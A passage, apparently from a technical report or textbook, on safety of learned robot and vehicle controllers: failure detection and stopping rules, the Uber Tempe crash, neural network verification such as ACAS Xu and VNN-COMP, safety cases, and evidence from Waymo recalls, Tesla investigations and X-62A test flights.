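The best windows covered roughly 2.5 to 4.5 seconds. That may be acceptable for an arm moving slowly over a table, but a vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels 5 to 9 metres in that time.

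### How many alarms are real

Failures are common in these tests. In the black-cup experiment, 20 of 50 attempts failed. A robot in regular use should fail much less often, so a larger share of its alarms would be false.

Suppose 2% of episodes end in failure, and a detector catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. Out of 10,000 episodes, 200 fail and the detector catches 180. It also raises 490 false alarms in the 9,800 successful episodes, so only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27%, are real. Catching every failure would increase that share only to 29%, while reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would increase it to 65%.

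Current detectors may do much worse. In simulation, the perturbation method had a balanced accuracy of 0.76, which is the average of its accuracy on failed attempts and its accuracy on successful ones. If it caught 76% of failures and raised false alarms in 24% of successes, and 2% of episodes failed, only about 6% of its alarms would be real.

Whether the robot should stop for an alarm that is real 27% of the time depends on the losses from failing and from stopping. If failure means a dropped spoon, with a loss of 2, and stopping has a loss of 1, the robot should stop only when the probability of failure is above 50%, so it should carry on. It should stop if failure means an injury with a loss of 10,000.

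In the injury case, the robot should stop even when there is no alarm. Of the 9,330 episodes without an alarm, 20 are failures that the detector missed, a rate of 0.21%, or about 21 times the stopping threshold. The robot could justifiably continue whenever there was no alarm only if the detector caught about 99.5% of failures.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s). The software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

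The car's software changed its label for Herzberg several times, and each change reset the tracking, according to *Blind Spot*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI. Software needs an object's position at two or more moments to estimate its speed. When the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, it lost the evidence that she was walking into the car's path. Streetsblog (2019) quotes the NTSB's conclusion that the changing labels left the system "unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object".

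The sequence below combines the NTSB's findings with details from *Blind Spot* and Smart Cities Dive.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The software detects Herzberg |
| 1.5 s | She is partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around what it treats as a stationary object |
| 1.2 s | The software recognizes that a collision is imminent |
| 0.2 s | The car alerts the operator that it is slowing down |
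| 0.02 s | The operator begins to steer |

The car covered roughly 110 metres in those 5.6 seconds. It would have needed about 100 metres to stop at a gentle 2 m/s², the braking rate of the stopping robot in the first section. If it had started braking as soon as it detected an object it could not classify, it could have stopped in time without ever identifying it.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 24 metres from her. Immediate hard braking at 7 m/s² would have taken 29 metres to stop the car, so the car would still have hit her, but at about 18 mph instead of 39. The system was designed not to brake in an emergency if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the operator instead. The NTSB found that this increased the risk of testing on public roads.

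*Blind Spot* reports that Uber's developers had disabled the software's emergency braking because it behaved erratically. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving. Disabling unreliable automatic braking reduces false alarms, but it leaves a human operator as the only protection against a missed hazard.

### Handing control to a person

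The operator in Tempe was watching a video on a phone (Fortune, 2019) and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight as contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The NTSB also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying close attention to a system that seems to work. Uber had not developed effective measures against this complacency, and less than five months before the crash it had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

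A warning can bring a distracted operator's attention back, but it must come early enough for them to act. Suppose the operator needs two seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. At 20 m/s the car travels 40 metres in that time and another 29 metres under hard braking, so the warning must come about 3.4 seconds before impact. A warning when the software first detected Herzberg would have been early enough, but the actual alert came when the car was about 4 metres away. However, if many early warnings turn out to be false alarms, people may respond more slowly to a real one.

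Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That would have been enough time to avoid the collision without the operator's help.

### When stopping is dangerous

The stopping rule so far assumes that a stopped robot can do no harm. If stopping leads to harm with probability q, the robot should stop only when

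p − q > C/H.

Suppose a car's camera becomes unreliable on a motorway. Continuing slowly to the hard shoulder has a 0.1% risk of a crash, and stopping in the lane has a 0.2% risk. The car should keep moving, even though 0.1% is ten times the original threshold.

Stopping can also be unsafe for a robot arm. In Kim and colleagues' hotplate experiment, an arm that froze whenever it was uncertain would have left the wax to overheat. The safe action was to lift the pan. Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback for each situation, and the robot has to identify which situation it is in. If it is uncertain about that, it may not be able to determine which fallback is safe.

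Asking for help also takes time. KnowNo's robot can wait beside the microwave until someone tells it which bowl to use, but a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 100 metres during a five-second exchange with a remote operator, so it has to slow down or reach a safe place before it asks.

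## Verifying learned controllers and perception before use

Slowing down, stopping and asking for help all depend on the robot noticing a problem while it is running. Verification looks for dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test covers only the inputs that someone tried, but a proof can cover every input in a region. The usual property has the form

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y,

where f is the network, X a region of inputs and Y the set of allowed outputs. A verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

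### Bounding a two-neuron network by hand

Suppose the stopping robot is driving at 2 m/s, and a tiny network sets its braking b from the distance x:

h₁ = max(0, 3 − x), h₂ = max(0, 2 − x), b = 2h₁ − 2h₂.

The function max(0, ·) is a ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, and h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two neurons. The network doesn't brake beyond 3 metres, brakes harder as the distance shrinks from 3 to 2 metres, and brakes at 2 m/s² within 2 metres. An engineer wants to prove that it brakes at at least 1 m/s² at every distance from 1 to 2 metres.

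Interval bound propagation passes the whole range of inputs through the network, one layer at a time. If x is between 1 and 2, then h₁ is between 1 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1. The lower bound on b combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives 2 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 0. The upper bound is 2 × 2 − 2 × 0 = 4. The proof therefore fails, although the network brakes at exactly 2 m/s² throughout this range.

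The bounds are loose because h₁ is lowest at 2 metres and h₂ is highest at 1 metre, and the robot can't be in both places at once. In a deep network, every layer starts from the loose intervals of the layer before, so the looseness usually grows.

Branch-and-bound splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately:

| Distances bounded together | Bounds on braking |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 m | 0 to 4 m/s² |
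| Two pieces of 0.5 m | 1 to 3 m/s² in each |
| Four pieces of 0.25 m | 1.5 to 2.5 m/s² in each |

A single split is enough to prove the property here. But halving the range of every input gives 2ⁿ pieces for n inputs, which is too many to check for an image. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes splitting on neurons instead. The verifier assumes that a neuron is on in one branch and off in the other, so its ReLU is linear in both.

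Modern verifiers also replace the intervals with linear functions of the input. Between 1 and 2 metres, h₁ is 3 − x and h₂ is 2 − x, so x cancels and b is exactly 2 without splitting. The bounds become loose again when a neuron could be either on or off, because the verifier then has to enclose the bent ReLU between straight lines.

### ACAS Xu

The founding example of this field is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another. Its designers proposed compressing a large table of rules by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*). Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs one of five advisories, either a weak or strong turn to one side or the other,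 or no turn.

One of the ten standard properties requires the network to command a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, for a total of 186 verification problems. The first attempts took between seconds and days per problem, and some never finished.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools now solve all 186 verification problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them.

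### What verifiers can solve in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, solved 94% of them, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Nearly a third of the problems concerned small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the rest.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Property | Solved by the best tool |
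|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules for turn advisories | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | Output stays close to a simpler model's | 60 of 60 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 0.5–7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 36 of 45 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 178 of 200 |
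| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

The largest network in the table has a perfect record, so size is not the only difficulty. The tools solved 36 traffic-sign problems, all by finding counterexamples, and none proved that a sign would keep its label. The properties can also be very narrow. A typical camera movement in MetaRoom is 0.01 millimetres, which a robot travelling at 2 m/s covers in five millionths of a second.

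Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and one tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug. The organizers subtract 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as they award for a right one, but they can only penalize errors they detect. On one set of 200 image problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the next best tool reported 123. A false proof could easily go unnoticed there because the designers had removed problems with easily found counterexamples, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

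Ladner and colleagues therefore want tools to eventually output proofs that other software can check. This would matter even more for tools like Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck came second and had no detected errors.

### From one decision to a whole journey

We can infer little about what happens next from a property of a single decision. The two-neuron network brakes at 2 m/s² when the robot is 1.2 metres from the obstacle, as required, but a robot that reaches that point at 4 m/s will still crash.

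Closed-loop verification follows the network and the machine together. It starts from a set of possible states, bounds the network's outputs over that set, and uses the equations of motion to enclose every state the machine could be in one step later. It then repeats this from the new set. Suppose the robot starts 1.8 to 2.0 metres away at 2 m/s and the network updates the braking every half second. Interval bounds give the following reachable sets:

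| Time | True distance and speed | Computed distance and speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.80–2.00 m, 2 m/s | 1.80–2.00 m, 2 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.05–1.25 m, 1 m/s | 1.00–1.30 m, 0.8–1.2 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.80–1.00 m, stopped | 0.57–1.18 m, 0–0.5 m/s |

After one second, the computed range of distances is already three times as wide as the true range, because the calculation combines the shortest distance with the highest speed, which never occur together. A verifier can narrow the computed range by splitting the starting set, or by treating several steps as one calculation that tracks which distances and speeds occur together. It can also work backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to it.

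Bak and Tran worked backwards in this way for ACAS Xu. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and another aircraft flying straight at constant speed. They also rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid so they could run the networks on every grid point instead of bounding their outputs.

Verification found paths to a near mid-air collision within a minute, and the original networks without rounding failed on these paths too. On one path, the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when the system turned it back into danger. For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, verification proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. It found another failure at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

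Random simulation would probably have missed that failure. For encounters that began at different altitudes, Bak and Tran found an average of about one failure per 21 million simulations. None of the failures in 150 million such simulations involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

### No formula for an image of a runway

ACAS Xu takes five numbers as input, and an engineer can write down the range of each. For camera images, the input region X would have to be something like "all images of a pedestrian", and nobody has a formula for that set. Verifiers often instead use all images that differ from a given photograph by small pixel changes, but this leaves out most of what varies in practice, such as lighting, clothing and posture.

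Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, faced this problem with an aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 m/s. A camera on its wing supplies images, from which a network estimates the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. The steering angle is then

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

To verify a controller that steers an aircraft using runway images, Katz and colleagues trained a second network, a generator, to produce such images. The generator takes the aircraft's true position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, each with a known range. The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into small cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and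 worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

The proof required reducing the original colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey images of 8 by 16. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains that a smaller network also had to replace the first image generator to make the analysis tractable. The training images came from 200 metres of one runway in a flight simulator. To check the generator's coverage, Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. This check can reveal variation the generator misses within those 200 metres, but not at another airport.

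If the camera only has to detect simple shapes, geometry can replace a learned generator. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses the equations of a perspective camera to relate an aircraft's position to its view of the runway during landing. These equations describe the runway's outline but not skid marks or glare.

### A larger test: emergency braking

Akinwande and colleagues trained a world model to act as the camera. Its extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can choose which conditions a proof should cover. They applied their verifier to a simulated car that must stop before an obstacle. The car starts up to 60 metres away at up to 30 m/s, and they divided these starting states into 10,000 cells. The table compares their results with those of *Scalable Surrogate Verification*.

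| Camera model and verifier | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, *Scalable Surrogate Verification* | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey images, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour images, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The two grey-image rows both use the generator from the earlier work, and the colour row uses the new world model. Nearly all of the colour row's undecided cells are ones the verifier had not yet analysed.

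Most of the unsafe cells are unsafe because of the car's braking limit, not the network. The car can brake at no more than about 7.9 m/s², so even full braking would not stop it in time from roughly 32% of the starting states.

The more accurate perception network was harder to verify. The colour results use a simplified network that misjudged distances by 0.38 metres on average. A larger network was off by 0.17 metres, but the verifier proved only 10 cells safe with it in about 10 GPU-hours, compared with 120 cells for the simplified network. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels and came from a driving simulator. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for the modelled camera, and that nothing formally links it to a real one.

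### Replacing the camera with its errors

An engineer can also leave the images out of the proof and assume a limit on the perception error. If the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres, the verifier only has to check the controller for every estimate within 0.3 metres of the true distance. This is much easier, but someone still has to show that the limit holds.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used measured error rates instead of a fixed limit. They tested TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing network, on 11,108 images. They sorted the heading errors into three classes and counted how often the network confused them. For example, it assigned 37.7% of the images in the third class to the first. Probabilistic model-checking software can use these rates to calculate the probability that the aircraft ever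 strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees. Because the rates come from a limited sample, they also calculated confidence intervals for the result.

A runtime guard accepts an image only if it satisfies rules extracted from the network. About 82% of the images passed. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts or switches to a safe mode.

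The analysis assumes that the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images. It also draws each step's error independently, whereas real errors tend to persist. Suppose the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after five wrong readings in a row, and 10% of readings are wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that five given readings are all wrong is 0.001%. If low sun causes the errors and lasts for the whole turn, the probability could be close to 10%.

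### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation can test the complete system, including the full-size network and detailed images. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a testing tool called VerifAI varied conditions such as the aircraft's starting position and ran TaxiNet for 30 seconds in each simulation. Boeing's main requirement was for the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

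If 1,000 randomly chosen runs all meet the requirement, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3% under the simulated conditions. The ACAS Xu results show how weak this evidence is for rare failures. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) instead deliberately searches for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that makes the taxiing aircraft fail. This search found more plausible failures than the comparison methods. It is good at exposing problems, but it does not estimate how often they occur, and a search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none.

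### Assembling a safety case

None of these methods is enough by itself, so developers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), or UL 4600, requires one for products such as driverless cars. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the third edition also covers driverless trucks.

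UL 4600 lists topics that a safety argument must address, including machine learning and sensing, and gives many prompts about what could go wrong. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that older car standards are insufficient for highly automated driving because they address only faults in hardware and software, or functions inadequate for their purpose.

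A much shortened safety case for the taxiing aircraft might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft stays on the taxiway if position estimates are within 1 metre | Closed-loop proof | A wrong model of the steering |
| Estimates are almost always within 1 metre at this airport | Tests on recorded images | New markings, snow or low sun |
| The guard rejects most of the remaining images | Tests with glare and a dirty lens | A fault nobody thought to test |
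| The aircraft can stop safely when the guard rejects images | Brake tests and operating rules | Another aircraft close behind |

The proof supports only the first claim and depends on the second. Records from real operation can later confirm or refute all four claims, although it takes a very large number of miles to gather enough evidence about rare accidents. A complete safety case can still be wrong, and the standard describes its own requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

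### Is verification proving the right thing?

Bak and Tran object that most research on ACAS Xu proves properties of single decisions rather than that the system avoids collisions, which is its purpose. The camera results are open to a similar objection because they cover only tiny images, or changes far smaller than those a robot meets every day. A closed-loop proof for a generated runway may also not hold on a real one. Nobody has come close to verifying a vision-language-action model in a real kitchen.

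Defenders of verification reply that nobody needs to verify the large network. In the Simplex arrangement described earlier, a small verified controller can take over from a large unverified one, so a proof about the small controller may be enough. Existing tools can verify networks of this size. VNN-COMP included 12 problems on learned safety certificates, which are functions meant to define a safe set, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools solved all 12, proving six certificates correct and six wrong. *Provably Safe AI* goes further and argues against assuming that developers must deploy the neural network itself.

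This reply is convincing when the small part has its own reliable sensor. If the fallback relies on the same camera, engineers again have to specify images. For the taxiing aircraft, satellite positioning could provide an independent check. At 5 m/s, braking at 2 m/s², the aircraft needs 6.25 metres to stop, and at a heading error of 35 degrees it drifts about 3.6 metres sideways in that distance. A rule that triggers braking 4 metres from the centreline would therefore stop it within the 8-metre limit, leaving 0.4 metres for positioning errors and delays. An engineer can prove this without a model of the camera, and the rule would not interfere as long as TaxiNet stays within the 1.5 metres that Boeing requires.

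## Evidence from robotaxis, test aircraft and medical screening

A safety case makes predictions about rare accidents, which records of real operation can test. A record with no failures is often weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and a simple formula gives the highest failure rate consistent with that record.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

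(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

For fatal crashes, each mile can count as a trial. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show a lower death rate, a robotaxi fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death, or 395 million with one. Showing that it is ten times as safe would take 2.5 billion miles without a death.

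Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. The company does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

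### Waymo's crash record

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. The table gives the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

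We calculated the intervals in the last column from the crash counts implied by Waymo's figures (about 3, 183 and 80), treating the human rates as exact. Waymo's method also allows for chance variation in the human data, but this makes little difference because the human drivers covered so many more miles. The first row is based on only about three crashes, but even the pessimistic end of its interval is a large improvement.

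The reduction varies by type of crash. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For pedestrians, the figures are 93 and 7. For rear-end crashes, they are 169 and 88, a much smaller reduction. The published counts do not show how often the Waymo was the car in front.

### Which human drivers to compare with

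Waymo takes its human crash rates from police reports in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco comparison and 1.95 in the Phoenix one, while Waymo's rates are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56. The same quality of driving can therefore look like a 90% reduction in San Francisco and a 71% reduction in Phoenix.

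Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate therefore underestimates the human rate by about 40%.

An estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo adjusts the injury-crash rate for human drivers upward. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows are not corrected this way, so they are probably somewhat unfavourable to Waymo.

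The average driver may not be the right standard, because the human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. In an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million Waymo miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. The data are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the traffic they replace, but they don't establish that the cars crash less than a careful driver would.

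Quartz (2026) reports further reservations from outside analysts, who point out that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo's own researchers also did much of the analysis. They have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, and other researchers can check the crash counts against reports the company must file with the regulator.

The comparison also pools many versions of the software. By the rule of three, it would take about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that a new version's rate is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. Even a large fleet could need weeks to drive that far, and the company may have released another update by then.

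### School buses and a faulty update

One such update caused trouble in the autumn of 2025. US drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, and wait until the signals end. According to a letter from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the incident that first drew its attention involved a Waymo that came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and drove around it.

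Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software included a rule against blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that waiting for the bus took priority.

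Waymo said it believed a software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a different weakness, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. In Austin on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It asked an assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

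The car stopped, asked a relevant question and waited for the answer, as a system that asks for help should. But the person answered incorrectly, and KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people answer correctly. Without the question, the car might have stayed stopped. A designer could require a second opinion whenever the answer would let the car go and the cameras still show what may be a stop arm.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into whether the 2025 fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

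Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix. This proves that the fix did not end the problem, but it doesn't show whether the fix reduced it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the later period lasted almost a year. Suppose there were 10 incidents a month for two months and then 2.5 a month for ten. In that case, 25 of the 45 incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that outsiders can't calculate the actual rates because NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential.

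Bot Mutiny also quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. We can't apply the rule of three here because nobody has published n, the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in that period. That number must have been low during the summer holidays. Some violations may also have gone uncited, since a citation requires someone to record the violation and report it.

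### Construction zones and closed lanes

The freeway recalls followed a similar course. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction area. Waymo decided on a recall in June. The recall, filed with NHTSA as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles.

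According to the filing, the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The new software was meant to correct both problems. It also slows the car when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone, which is the kind of response to uncertainty that the previous sections recommend. Waymo started to return to freeways on 25 June.

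*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a further eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. One car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's regulator called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it, and Waymo stopped its freeway trips nationwide.

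In late November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had not finished a remedy, so its cars are staying off freeways for now. The second concerned hand signals from police and other emergency workers. It came after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already completed a software update for this problem on 6 November.

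None of the closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury, and the crash comparison excludes freeways. So it can be true both that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes on city streets and that they repeatedly drove into places where people were working on the road. Construction workers have good reason to care about the closed-lane events even if the crash record keeps improving.

The dates also show that a fleet's miles are not independent trials. Five of the six Phoenix events happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area events happened on another. Every car runs nearly the same software, so a situation that makes one car fail is likely to make others fail too. A fleet can drive for months without encountering such a situation and then fail many times in a few hours. The rule of three does not account for this.

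### Seeing the hazard and acting wrongly

In several of these cases, the car seems to have detected the hazard, since it had stopped or was stopping for the school bus before the error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an earlier recall of cars that, on faster roads, slowed but did not stop when they detected a lane that might be too flooded to cross. The school-bus error came from a prediction about what the bus would do, combined with a bad order of priorities, and the flood error came from too weak a response to a detected hazard. Better cameras or a better calibrated detector would not have fixed either fault.

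The construction filing states that the Phoenix cars did not recognize the closure signs, but it does not say how many of the seven Bay Area cars missed the construction zone and how many detected it but gave priority to something else. Reuters' account in Claims Journal suggests that the software may have stopped following an officer's hand signals once the officer was out of sight, but it doesn't say whether the software kept any estimate of where the officer was.

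No filing gives a confidence score, a threshold or a rate of missed detections. The form has a field for the cause, which Waymo left blank in both the school-bus and the construction filings, although the description of the defect gives some of this information. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a car's software was wrong with high confidence, or had low confidence and was badly programmed to respond to it. For the Tempe crash, by contrast, federal investigators published a second-by-second account of what the software had detected.

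A detector's confidence scores give no warning of a child who is hidden from view. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo near a school in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026). When there are signs that a child might appear, the car has to drive slowly enough to stop for one it cannot see. Here the signs were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles.

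### Tesla and the detection of poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies on cameras and requires a human driver to supervise it. In October 2024, the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the system could detect when such conditions reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

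In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million cars. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, Tesla's software for detecting degraded camera performance either failed to recognize the poor visibility or gave no warning until just before the crash. The agency raised this as a concern during its investigation, not as a final finding. Crash reports also cannot be used to estimate how often the software correctly detects fog or glare, because they leave out drives that end safely.

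As in the Tempe crash, a late warning does little to help the driver. With the same two-second reaction and hard braking as in that example, a car at 30 m/s (67 mph) needs about 124 metres to stop. If fog hides everything beyond 80 metres, a warning triggered by the obstacle will always come too late. The system has to detect the fog and either slow the car or alert the driver before any obstacle is visible.

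### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that a computer can fly it. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the school and the research agency DARPA conducted 21 test flights with the aircraft controlled by machine-learning agents, including agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the tests. In September 2023, the aircraft flew practice dogfights against a piloted F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

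Safety pilots aboard could switch the agents off, and DARPA reported that they did not have to during the dogfights. If 1,200 miles per hour was the aircraft's closing speed, a pilot would have had only about 1.1 seconds to react at that distance. Limits set beforehand therefore mattered as much as the pilots. The agents had to follow the Air Force's training rules for air combat, which include minimum altitudes and a minimum separation between aircraft. The X-62A can also disengage its experimental controls automatically when the flight exceeds set limits, returning the aircraft to its standard controls and the safety pilot. This is the Simplex arrangement from the section on shields, with a person as part of the fallback.

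The flights showed that a learned agent can fly a real fighter aggressively within such limits, but they provide very little evidence about accident rates. Even if all 21 flights had passed without a dangerous event, the rate of such events could still be as high as 14% per flight, by the rule of three. Because the flights had safety pilots and automatic limits, we also can't tell from the outcomes alone how safe the agents would be without them.

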